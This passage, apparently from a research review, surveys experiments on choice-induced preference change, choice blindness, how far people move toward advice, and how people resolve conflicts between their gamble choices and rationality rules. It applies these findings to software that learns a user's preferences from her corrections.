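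Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, explain how deliberating over a choice could change later ratings. In their example, a person rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. When she has to choose between them, she can't decide by taste, so she thinks about health and picks the orange. Health is still on her mind when she rates them again, and the orange now scores higher.

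In their models, a decision works like a running score that starts at zero. At each moment, a little noisy evidence moves the score towards one option or the other, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. Dividing the final score by the time taken and by the efficiency with which evidence builds up gives an estimate of how much better the chosen option is. The spread is the difference between this estimate and the earlier ratings. Even the simplest version produces a spread, because the score stops when one option is ahead, and that lead is partly due to luck. In two other versions, evidence about pleasure and nutrition builds up separately, and in one of these the two kinds of evidence can start building up at different times.

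Lee and Pezzulo ran the three models on data from 457 people in two earlier snack experiments. People had shown more spread when each snack was better in a different way, and only the models with separate attributes reproduced this. But all three models greatly overestimated the spread. For difficult choices, it averaged 0.08 in the human data and between 0.23 and 0.31 in the models. Some overestimate is expected, since the models give the spread at the moment of choice and part of it fades before the next rating.

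They conclude that this kind of model can fully explain the spread without dissonance, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In the experiment with the nonsense flashes, people had no attributes to think about, yet their ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose. Reminders during the second rating also wouldn't have made so much difference to Salti and colleagues' results if all of the change had happened earlier. It seems more likely that people refine their opinions while choosing and also adjust them later to fit what they believe they chose.

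### Getting the option one rejected

Striking evidence for that later adjustment comes from experiments in which people are wrong about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and handed over the chosen photograph so that they could explain their choice. In some trials, the experimenters used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some mentioned details that only that face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

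People can miss switches between tastes and smells as well as between faces. At a supermarket stand, shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. Researchers then secretly gave them the other to sample and asked why they preferred it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they noticed less than half the time.

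In a later experiment with faces, people saw the same pairs again and chose a second time. They picked the face they had originally chosen in 93% of cases when there had been no switch, but in 56% when there had been one. When they rated each face on its own at the end of the experiment, they also tended to give higher ratings to the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. The artefact in free-choice experiments can't explain these higher ratings, because people had shown a preference for the other face when they first chose.

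Another experiment used gambles, such as a choice between a 45% chance of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. Participants made a series of choices, then saw them again with some reversed and said whether they wanted to keep them. Very few noticed the reversals, and they were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with their own. When they chose a third time, their attitude to risk had shifted toward the reversed choices, and for some probabilities it had reversed completely. No real money was at stake, and *Does choice change preferences?* lists hypothetical choices among the typical problems of this literature, along with deception and unreliable measures of preference.

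Johansson and his co-workers ran what seems like a harder test, on political opinions, a few weeks before the Swedish general election of 2010. They asked people in the streets of Malmö and Lund how they intended to vote and what they thought about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. The experimenter secretly replaced their answers with a set that favoured the other side, asked them to justify some of these answers, and added up the score with them. People noticed only about 20% of the altered answers. When they did, they usually assumed they had misread the question, and they could correct the answer. After any corrections, the final score still favoured the coalition they had not supported for 91% of participants.

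The experimenter then asked again how they intended to vote. Of every 100 participants, about 10 had switched from firm support for one coalition to firm support for the other, 22 had gone from firm support to undecided, 3 had gone from undecided to a clear intention, and 10 still supported their coalition but were much less sure. Johansson and colleagues say that more than half were open to changing sides, but this includes the 12 in 100 who were undecided both before and after. About 45 in 100 changed their answer, and a few of them might have done so anyway.

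These three experiments measured everything in a single session, so they don't show whether anyone voted differently or still preferred the other face a month later. Johansson and colleagues consider it one of the most urgent tasks in this research to track such effects over longer periods.

### Small movements or reversals

An ordinary choice changes ratings slightly, while a false belief about what one chose can reverse the next choice. These results are more compatible than they seem, because a slight change in preference can reverse a choice between near-equals. The 44% therefore doesn't by itself show a large change in preference. The ratings are better evidence of a large change, since people rated the two faces in more or less the opposite order after a switch.

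The voting results are harder to explain as a slight change, because a person who goes from firmly right-wing to firmly left-wing has crossed the whole scale in a few minutes. But such people were a small minority, and over 40% of participants hardly moved, so the average change in voting intention would describe neither group.

Some people may also have changed their answers without changing their evaluation. Someone who sees left-leaning answers that look like her own may reasonably conclude that she is more left-wing than she thought, just as she might trust a diary over her memory. Johansson and colleagues argue that participants who merely wanted to appear consistent would have stuck to their original voting intention, which they had given on the same scale. Their argument makes politeness a less likely explanation, but participants could still have been honestly mistaken about their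 own views.

### Misreporting a person's past choices

A program that learns from corrections often keeps a record of a person's choices, and may show her the record or a summary of it. Suppose the woman who changes "Best regards," to "Thanks," reads in her settings that she prefers formal endings. She may notice the mistake and correct it. If she doesn't, she may believe the setting and leave the next "Best regards," alone, and the program will count this as evidence that the setting is right.

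The results for faces give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose a program has recorded 1,000 of a user's choices, 50 of them wrongly, and checks them by offering her the same choices again. If it doesn't show her the record first, and she is as consistent as the participants were, she will agree with about 4 of the 50 errors. If it does show her the record, and she responds as the participants did after a switch, she will agree with 22, so the check would count almost half of the errors as correct. The real figure could be much lower, because the participants held the photograph and explained why they liked it, whereas few people study their settings.

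The program can avoid most of this problem by asking before it shows its record, and by keeping the original choices so that someone can check the summary against them. But even an accurate record can influence her. In their experiment, Salti and colleagues used only true reminders and told people to ignore them, yet the effect of choosing was two and a half times as large with the reminders as without.

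## How far people move after advice

Advice gives people someone else's opinion, whereas Salti and colleagues' experiment gave them reminders of their own choices. The effect of advice is easier to measure because most experiments on it use numbers for both the advice and the response.

In the standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, a participant (the judge) first estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an estimate from someone else (the advisor) and gives a final answer. Researchers measure her response by the weight of advice:

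weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person's first answer is 100, the advice is 200 and her final answer is 130, the weight on the advice is 30/100 = 0.3. It would be 0 if she stayed at 100 and 1 if she moved to 200.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. Each student then saw their own answer next to another student's and could revise it, earning a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. On average, students moved 27% of the way from their own answer to the advice, a weight of 0.27. In the sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first answer is 1905 and the advice is 1830. A student who gave the advice that weight would move 20 of the 75 years and answer 1885.

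Noise can inflate the measured weight of advice, because researchers usually record a weight of 0 when someone moves away from the advice and a weight of 1 when someone overshoots it. Suppose a judge says 100, ignores the advice, and then gives 90, 100 or 110 with equal probability. If the advice was 110, her weights are −1, 0 and 1, but they are recorded as 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33. If the advice was 200, the recorded average is only 0.03. This probably had little effect on Yaniv's results, since the students could see their first answers and over 95% of final answers lay between the first answer and the advice.

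### The average shift

A meta-analysis of 129 data sets and 17,296 participants found that people moved 39% of the way toward the advice on average (a weight of 0.39). What experimenters told people about the advisor made the clearest difference. People moved 48% of the way on average when the advice seemed high-quality, for instance because it came from an expert or combined several people's answers. They moved 37% of the way when the description was neutral, such as "another participant", and 32% when the advice seemed poor, for instance because it came from a novice. The difference between 32% and 37% is small, and the meta-analysis is inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant.

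These averages may be too high, because studies that found small shifts seem to be missing from the literature. Correcting for this lowers the averages to 41% for high-quality advice, 36% for neutral advice and 29% for low-quality advice. The correction infers the missing studies from the pattern of the published ones, so it is only a rough guide.

The average also varies a lot between experiments. The meta-analysis estimates a variance of 0.012 within studies and 0.015 between them, which together give a standard deviation of about 0.16. So about a third of experimental conditions should have a true average below 0.23 or above 0.55. Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture didn't explain the differences, although the meta-analysis included little data on children or people over 65.

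### Averaging and choosing

Only 20% of the 450 answers in Yaniv's experiment had a weight between about 0.4 and 0.6, although an average weight of 0.39 might suggest that people typically give advice a bit less weight than their own opinion. Another 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less, and 22% had a weight of about 0.7 or more. Since the experiment's overall average was 0.27, the 58% must have averaged about 0.1 or less, so in many of those cases the students can hardly have moved at all.

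In 2009 Soll and Larrick found that the weights people give to advice usually have three peaks, at 0 (keeping their own estimate), at 1 (adopting the advice) and somewhere in between. In four experiments, people chose one estimate or the other in nearly half of all cases, averaged the two equally in about 20%, and used some other mixture in the rest. A mean weight of 0.3 could therefore describe an answer that few people gave.

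Averaging one's own estimate with the advice is usually more accurate than choosing between them. Suppose the judge and the advisor make independent, unbiased errors with variances J and A. The average of their estimates has an error variance of (J + A)/4. If the advisor is the more accurate of the two, choosing the advice gives an error variance of A, so averaging does better whenever J is less than 3A. With J at 2 and A at 1, averaging gives 0.75 and choosing the advice gives 1. With J at 4 and A still at 1, averaging gives 1.25, so choosing the advice is better. But a judge who chooses also has to know which estimate is better, and she may pick the wrong one.

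If a person knows the variance of her own errors (J) and of her adviser's (A), the best weight for the advice is J/(J + A). That is 50% when the two people are equally accurate, which is why researchers describe an average weight of 39% as too low. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight by 0.17, the average shortfall from the best weight, would have reduced his students' errors by only another 3 to 6%.

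Yaniv attributes the low weights to people knowing the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. Students whose first answers were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others. This fits Yaniv's account, because the more accurate students presumably had more reasons to recall. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested this explanation against another, that people overrate their own judgement, and found that neither adequately accounted for the results. In its experiment, people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though both tasks gave them identical feedback on the sources' accuracy.

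If a program asks a woman how formal her email should be before showing her a draft, she may respond less to a suggestion because she then has her own answer to defend.

### Decline, adopt or compromise

If people respond to advice in different ways, a model should describe those ways separately. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) presents a two-stage model. In the first stage, the judge declines the advice (weight 0), adopts it (weight 1), or decides to compromise. In the second, a judge who decided to compromise picks a weight between 0 and 1.

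The average weight is therefore

P(adopt) + P(compromise) × μ

where μ is the average weight among people who compromise. Suppose 100 people each say 100 and receive advice of 200. If 40 decline, 10 adopt and 50 compromise with an average weight of 0.4, the overall average is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The mean final answer is 130, but 40 people are still at 100, 10 are at 200, and the other 50 are spread around 140. The model has another parameter for how widely these 50 are spread.

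Now suppose a more impressive advisor raises the average to 0.4. Perhaps ten of the people who would have declined now adopt the advice, or the same people compromise as before but move 60% of the way instead of 40%. An experimenter who reports only the average can't tell which happened. In the model, a feature such as the advisor's reputation can separately affect the chances of declining, compromising or adopting and the size of the compromise.

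Himmelstein and Budescu used the model to reanalyse three earlier studies. One had found that people give more weight to advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm. In the reanalysis, labelling advice as algorithmic made people more likely to adopt it completely, but had no comparable effect on how far they moved when they compromised. If users give a program's suggestions more weight on average, the increase could therefore come from a few more users adopting them completely. Himmelstein and Budescu call the first stage a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort judgement, but the model uses only people's answers, which don't measure effort.

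*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference talk by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied the model to over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a lot between studies and between people, and in some studies more people declined the advice than compromised.

This fits reasonably well with Soll and Larrick's figures, in which people made an outright choice in nearly half of cases, leaving slightly more than half for averages and other mixtures. The talk's published abstract gives no percentages, so it supports a ranking of the three responses but not a forecast of how many people will give each one. It does establish that a model in which everybody moves part of the way would be wrong about a substantial share of answers.

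### Near and distant advice

The distance between the advice and a person's first answer also affects how they respond. In a second experiment, Yaniv gave 48 students advice at three distances from their own answers. He divided the students into two groups by the accuracy of their first answers. The shifts in this table are approximate because they are the average weight multiplied by the average distance.

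| Average distance of advice | More accurate students: weight | Approximate shift | Less accurate students: weight | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.33 | 8 years | 0.44 | 11 years |
| 50 years | 0.27 | 14 years | 0.53 | 27 years |
| 94 years | 0.17 | 16 years | 0.49 | 46 years |

The more accurate students gave distant advice less weight, but they still moved their estimates about twice as many years for the most distant advice as for the nearest. People therefore seem less responsive to distant advice when one measures the fraction of the distance they move toward it, but more responsive when one measures the number of years.

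The experiment used only three distances, so it couldn't show what happens when advice is very close to a person's own estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, tested 15 distances between estimate and advice. They asked 27 students to estimate how far apart European capitals are, then showed them advice between 5% and 75% higher or lower than their own answer. The students believed the advice came from a person who had ranked seventh out of 100 in an earlier study, but a computer generated it from their own estimates.

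Students gave little weight to advice that was very close to their first answer. The weight rose steeply as the advice became more distant, then declined slowly. It was low for close advice mainly because students often kept their first answer. They kept it about 80% of the time when the advice was closest, but much less often once the advice was at least 20% away. The average amount they moved kept rising with distance, almost in a straight line. An experiment with 31 students on the calorie content of foods produced much the same pattern.

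Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat advice within a certain range as equivalent to their own answer. Rounding may be part of the reason. Suppose a student estimates 800 km, receives advice of 840 km, and would like to move 30% of the way, to 812 km. If she answers in multiples of 50, she will say 800 again and appear to have ignored the advice. But rounding can't explain why students became more confident in their answers after seeing close advice. They apparently took it as confirmation, so an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean that the advice had no effect.

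The reanalysis by Himmelstein and Budescu supports this account. They argue that close advice received little weight because people declined it at the first stage. People who compromised still gave more weight to their own estimates than to the advice.

If preferences respond in the same way, the loop between drafts and preferences described earlier might stop sooner. In that example, each draft moved the woman's preference for formality 20% of the way towards it, from 30 to an eventual 50. If drafts within 10 points of her preference had no effect, the first two would still move it to 46.8, but the third, at 56.4, would be too close to move it further. Most of the distortion would already have happened, because the early drafts are furthest from her preference and so move it most.

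### Advice on matters of taste

In nearly all of these experiments, the judge answers questions that have a correct answer, such as when the Suez Canal opened. An adviser's estimate gives her some evidence about the date, but the fact that an adviser likes arthouse films is evidence that she will like them only if the two have similar tastes.

In the meta-analysis, when the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on objective ones. The 55% isn't an estimate of how far people move on taste, because the subjective or uncertain questions included stock forecasts as well as ratings of services. A future stock price is a matter of fact, and people may follow advice about it because they have little idea what it will be. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that people revise tastes more readily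 than factual estimates.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *Forecasting another's enjoyment versus giving the right answer* (Van Swol, 2011), people took more advice on a difficult question with a correct answer than on a forecast about taste. Even this isn't a direct test of preference revision, because, as the title indicates, the taste task was to forecast what another person would enjoy.

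People may also accept advice for different reasons depending on the task. In a second experiment, where people talked face to face, whether the advisor gave information along with the recommendation predicted acceptance on the taste forecast but not on the other task. Most judge-advisor experiments give people only a number, whereas attempts to persuade people on political issues usually include arguments. Number-only experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond to a friend who explains why a film is good.

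The formula for the best weight, J/(J + A), can show when another person's taste should matter. Suppose a woman predicts on a 100-point scale how much she will enjoy a film, and her predictions are typically off by 20 points, so J is 20² = 400. If her close friend's enjoyment also differs from hers by 20 points, A is 400, and the friend's rating should get a weight of 50%. If a stranger's differs by 40 points, A is 1,600, and the stranger's rating should get 20%. These weights assume that the errors are independent and that nobody's ratings are consistently too high or too low. Once she has seen the film, she knows fairly well how much she enjoyed it, so J is close to zero and no one else's rating should move her much.

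An experiment on unfamiliar films might find large shifts in stated preferences even if people's tastes never changed, because the advice would help them predict their own reactions. An experiment on a style that someone has used for ten years might find almost no shift, so evidence about one wouldn't tell us much about the other.

Studies of taste suggest that similarity matters. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011) reports four studies in which people made choices about music after receiving recommendations. Those who drew finer distinctions between pieces of music preferred to follow an advisor with similar tastes rather than the majority. This preference was weaker among less discriminating listeners. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* presents a model in which consulting a crowd can help someone judge their own enjoyment. How much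 it helps depends on how finely the person discriminates, how diverse the crowd is, and how closely its preferences match the person's own.

People don't always use helpful advice. Discover's *In terms of enjoyment other people know you better than you do* describes a study in which people preferred their own forecasts of enjoyment even after learning how poor these were. Of the women in the study, 84% still believed they could forecast their enjoyment of a date more accurately with information that helped them imagine it. This looks much like the low weight people give to advice about facts, although a preference for one source over another doesn't show how far anyone would move.

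People therefore probably move towards other people's answers on matters of taste too, as Cosley and colleagues' users did when they shifted their film ratings towards the predictions on the screen. But the 39% figure shouldn't be applied to taste, because the music studies looked at whose recommendation people followed and so give no weight of advice to compare with the experiments on facts.

Many expressions of taste also leave no room for compromise. On a scale of whole stars, nobody can move from three to 3.3 after seeing a friend's four, and a woman who writes "Thanks," can't move part of the way to "Best regards,". If compromise were impossible in the example where 40 people declined, 10 adopted and 50 compromised, those 50 would have to either keep their original choice or adopt the suggestion. The share who adopted it could then be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the program couldn't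 predict that share from the average weight of 0.3.

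## What people do when shown that their choices conflict

The theories of minimal change assume that a person who finds a conflict in her preferences will repair it. A program could test this by showing her two of her choices that conflict, such as a rule in her settings and the email she has just written. Economists have run similar tests with gambles, because they can say exactly when two such choices conflict. They wanted to know whether people who break the standard rules of rational choice do so by mistake.

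### Rules, gambles and a chance to reconcile them

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports the experiment that started the current debate. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first looked at 18 rules for choosing between gambles and decided, for each one, whether to let the rule determine their choice or to choose for themselves. For example, if someone has chosen A over B and B over C, transitivity requires A over C.

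Six of the rules were standard, and six were control rules that prescribe the opposite. For someone who chooses A over B and B over C, the control version of transitivity prescribes choosing C over A. The remaining six rules were meaningless and made it harder to notice that each standard rule had an opposite. People who accept any rule an experimenter offers, whether to please or to save effort, should accept the control rules too.

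In the second block, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many taken from studies in which people had often broken the rules. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing.

Nielsen and Rehbeck paid each participant for one decision drawn at random from any block. If the decision was about a rule the participant had selected, they used the rule to choose a gamble for her and paid her the outcome. If she had turned the rule down, she chose the gamble herself. Original choices could still determine the payment even after participants revised them. Participants therefore had a reason to answer honestly each time, though not a strong one, since only one of dozens of decisions was paid and average earnings were about $14.

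The following three gambles illustrate a conflict. They come from a later version of the experiment in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026).

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| B | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| C | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose a woman picks C over B, because she would hate to end up with €3 when she could have had €9. She picks B over A, because with A she might get €5 when she could have had €14. Then she picks A over C for the chance of €24. The third choice conflicts with the first two, which by transitivity require her to pick C over A. Reversing any one of the three would remove the conflict. In 1991 Loomes, Starmer and Sugden offered 100 people the same gambles with prizes half as large, in pounds, and 21 of them made exactly these three choices.

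### What participants changed

Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. Those who had selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, and the difference could be due to chance.

This produced 468 conflicts with the standard rules. Participants changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47% of them, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict standing in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they changed both or ended up with a new conflict. The results varied a lot between rules:

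| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed gambles | Gave up rule | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | The favourite of three gambles stays the favourite when one of the others is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of winning more than any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | No circles | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
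| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both gambles share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | The same question gets the same answer | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All control rules | The opposite of the above | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The 47% figure depends on the mix of questions. Dominance accounted for 41% of all conflicts, and participants seldom changed their gambles to satisfy it. If each of the six rules counted equally, the average would be 57%.

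Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that a person made a mistake whenever she revises something and ends up consistent. On this reading, 60% of the conflicts came from mistakes, and in nearly four fifths of those the mistake was in the choice of gambles. They assume her later answer is the better guide to what she wants because she now sees the rule and her choices together. There is some reason for caution about this, because in a fifth of the conflicts with control rules, participants changed their gambles to obey a rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck had deliberately made unappealing.

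Some people may leave conflicts unresolved because they are tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, participants had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and faced more conflicts. In that version, the share rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

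### The reanalysis and a new experiment

Nielsen and Rehbeck counted every conflict separately, so a participant with ten conflicts had ten times the influence of a participant with one. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes* to correct for this. For each person and rule, they calculated the share of violations the person had repaired by changing gambles, then compared the standard rules with their opposites. People repaired a clearly larger share of violations of the standard rule than of its opposite for irrelevant alternatives and for transitivity. They found no robust difference for the other four rules.

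People did sometimes repair conflicts with the other four. Consistency had the highest rate of changed gambles in the table, at 79%, but only 5% of participants had selected its opposite. That led to seven conflicts, far too few for a useful comparison. The evidence is more informative for independence, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested online with 500 people. Those participants changed their gambles in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

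Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment online with 451 Americans, testing only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. In this sample 78% selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite. At least 29% must therefore have selected both, which suggests that many people didn't understand the rules or weren't paying attention. On average, people repaired 21% of their violations of the rule by changing gambles, and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The same calculation gives 71% and 17% for the original laboratory data. People online still repaired more violations of the rule than of its opposite, but the gap shrank from 54 percentage points to 14. No new experiment of this kind has tested transitivity, so that result still rests on the 41 conflicts in the laboratory.

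Bayle and colleagues suggest possible reasons why people repair circles but not violations of independence. One is that people can't see the conflict, because independence, dominance and branch independence all involve combinations of gambles. Another is that people understand independence and reject it. If people can't see the conflict, a good explanation should lead them to repair it.

### Arguments for both sides

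In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tried explaining the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Under this principle, if two gambles pay the same when certain tickets win, those tickets shouldn't affect the choice between the gambles. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices, showed them an argument for choosing the other way, and let them choose again. Violations remained common. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, even on a problem where most of them then made choices consistent with it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) describe this experiment as puzzling in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*.

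Humphrey and Kruse repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments. Herweg and colleagues treat their work as confirming the older finding. After reading an argument, 32 people started following the principle and 33 stopped, so 44% of participants switched. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the number of people who broke the principle rose only from 60 to 61.

Among people who had broken the principle, 53% switched to following it after reading an argument for it. Among those who had followed it, 36% switched to a particular way of breaking it after reading an argument for that. Some of this switching is probably noise, which the study couldn't measure because nobody chose again without reading an argument. The rest shows that a clear explanation can move people in either direction, which is a reason to doubt that the choice people make after an explanation is their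 true one.

### People who never accepted the rule

Herweg and colleagues suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the standard rules, partly because the absurd control rules could make the standard ones look good by comparison. They left out the control rules and called the standard ones "choice assistants". They also let everyone revise, whether or not they had a conflict. Most participants saw the gambles in formats that showed which prizes each would pay in the same event, as in the table of gambles A, B and C, so they could see what they might regret.

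In the main analysis, 237 people at the University of Bonn considered four rules. The share who wanted a rule to choose for them ranged from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake only if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it. They called it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About a quarter of the 948 person-rule pairs fell into one of these two groups, and 70% of those were intentional.

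This seems to reverse Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, but much of the difference comes from whom each experiment counts. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a chance to reconcile only to people who had selected the rule. Someone who never accepted a rule has no conflict to resolve when their choices break it. When Herweg and colleagues also excluded people who had initially rejected the rule, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity.

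The definitions also make it easier for a violation to count as intentional than as a mistake. Someone who rejected the rule at the start, broke it, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything counts as an intentional violator, whereas a mistake requires changing at least one gamble. Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their result, and point out that people changed their view of the rule in 29% of the intentional cases and only 3% of the mistakes. This shows that some intentional violators were paying attention, but gives little evidence about the other 71%.

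### How far risk preferences moved

Benjamin and colleagues used a finer scale than counts of reversed choices, which can't show how far a preference moved. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, with payoffs given as yearly spending from age 65. One choice was between $150,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000.

Economists often summarise such choices by relative risk aversion, a number that is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff and higher for more cautious people. In the standard formula, the utility of spending c is

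u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

where γ is relative risk aversion (when γ is 1, the utility is the logarithm of c). Someone with a γ of about 1.6 would be indifferent between the two investments above.

The students faced essentially the same choices in several formats, such as a gamble in two stages and the same gamble with the probabilities already multiplied out. Benjamin and colleagues then showed them pairs of answers that differed and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both. Students could change one answer, both or neither. If their choices were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they could rank the options or tick a box to decline. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure.

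These 237 students repaired 46% of the conflicting pairs they saw and 73% of the circles. Conflicts between formats fell from 22% of the possible number at the start of the first session to 8% at the end of the second.

Benjamin and colleagues also tested whether the students' underlying preferences had changed, using a model in which each answer reflects the student's risk aversion plus a random error. At the start, the typical student's risk aversion, γ, was about 0.67, which makes an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 a year worth about $72,000 a year for certain. They found no systematic change in average risk aversion over the stages of revision or between the sessions.

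The variance of the errors, however, fell by about 70%. By the paper's estimates, an error of one standard deviation at the start made a student look either about 13 times as risk-averse as she really was or only a thirteenth as risk-averse. By the end, the factor was about four. So the students revised many answers, but the revisions mainly made their answers less erratic and changed the average little.

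The share of risky choices rose by about 0.4 percentage points per stage. The model can explain this rise without a change in preference. A student with a γ of 0.67 would take the riskier option in all of these investments, so her cautious choices count as errors, and she makes fewer of them as she revises.

The result holds only for the average student, and even those estimates are noisy. The model also assumes that everyone's risk aversion shifts by the same proportion within a session. If some students had become bolder and others more cautious, the model would have treated those changes as error. That possibility is worth taking seriously because 65 people crossed over in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment.

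### Mistakes, changes of mind and compliance

Benjamin and colleagues asked some of the students why they had revised their choices. In 46% of cases the students said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take the second answer to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better, but it could equally mean that the preferences were new. In about 1% of cases the students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people may not notice this motive or admit to it.

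Pairs of answers that already agreed provide better evidence against compliance. The students saw many of these too, with the same question about whether the answers should match, and changed them only 2% of the time. Merely being asked to reconsider therefore doesn't explain the revisions. But a student who reads that she chose differently in two similar situations may still feel that she is supposed to change an answer.

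Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, although that investment was no longer available. The rate of these conflicts was 14% at both the start and the end. If students had simply been agreeing with the experimenters, this rate should have fallen as the rates of other conflicts did.

The students' first answers in the two sessions matched 68% of the time, and their final answers matched 72% of the time. This small increase suggests that revision brought their answers a little closer to something stable, as well as making them more consistent within each session. Most of that consistency was lost between sessions. The average number of circles per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session but was back at 0.8 when the second began. Most students faced new amounts of money by then, so the circles returned more because students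 hadn't formed a habit of avoiding them than because they had forgotten earlier decisions.

Compliance is harder to dismiss as an explanation in the online test of independence, because people changed their gambles just as often to follow a rule as to follow its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck also found that people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts with independence and gave up the rule in 17%. People with above-average scores changed their gambles in 27% and gave up the rule in 30%. The lower scorers may have trusted the rule more than their own judgement, which isn't quite the same as wanting to please.

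People who revised circular choices, or choices swayed by irrelevant alternatives, were therefore most plausibly correcting mistakes, because they repaired more violations of the sensible rule than of its opposite. For independence, the evidence fits confusion, compliance or a reasoned rejection of the rule about equally well.

### Conflicts that never end in agreement

Suppose a woman has approved a rule in her settings that emails to the dean stay under 100 words, and she then writes one of 150 words. The program shows her the rule and the email side by side. If she behaved like the participants in the original laboratory experiment, she would shorten the email in 47 cases out of 100, drop the rule in 13, and change nothing in 37. These rates come from choices about small gambles and may be very different for emails, but a program designed on the assumption that she would always resolve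 the conflict would probably often be wrong.

The program could also misread her silence. It could take the unchanged rule as confirmed and keep drafting emails that are too short for her, or take the unchanged email as a rejection of the rule and delete something she may still want. She might be tired, might not have seen the conflict, or might think this email is a reasonable exception. Asking again until the rule and the email agree is a poor way to find out, because people who face more conflicts seem to leave more of them unresolved, and some who do give in may only be complying. The program would do better to keep both the rule and the exception, note the circumstances, and later ask her once when the rule should apply.

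The usual kind of learner also cannot represent some lasting conflicts. If someone keeps choosing C over B, B over A, and A over C, no single utility function fits all three choices. A coactive learner that gives each gamble a fixed value will therefore mispredict at least one of these choices, however long it trains. Its guarantee would have to include a slack term for this error that does not shrink with more training.

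## Whether attitudes drift or switch over time

The students in those experiments revised their choices because somebody had shown them a conflict. Attitudes can also change over months or years without being prompted. The best-developed theory of how they might change suddenly is the cusp model. It comes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about how a gradual change in one quantity can cause a sudden change in another.

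### The cusp model

Chen and Chen (2017), in *Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research*, describe a quantity Y that changes at the rate

a + bY − Y³

and settles where this rate is zero. In research on attitudes, Y is how strongly a person is for something (positive) or against it (negative). The number a usually stands for the information she has, and is positive if that information favours the thing. The number b stands for her involvement, or how much the issue matters to her. Sobkowicz (2012), in *Discrete Model of Opinion Changes Using Knowledge and Emotions as Control Variables*, uses emotional agitation for b instead, and expects it to go along with involvement.

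If b is zero or negative, the equation a + bY − Y³ = 0 has one solution for every a, so the information alone determines where the attitude settles. If b is positive, the equation has three solutions whenever 27a² is less than 4b³. The middle solution is unstable, so even a slight push moves the attitude towards one of the outer two.

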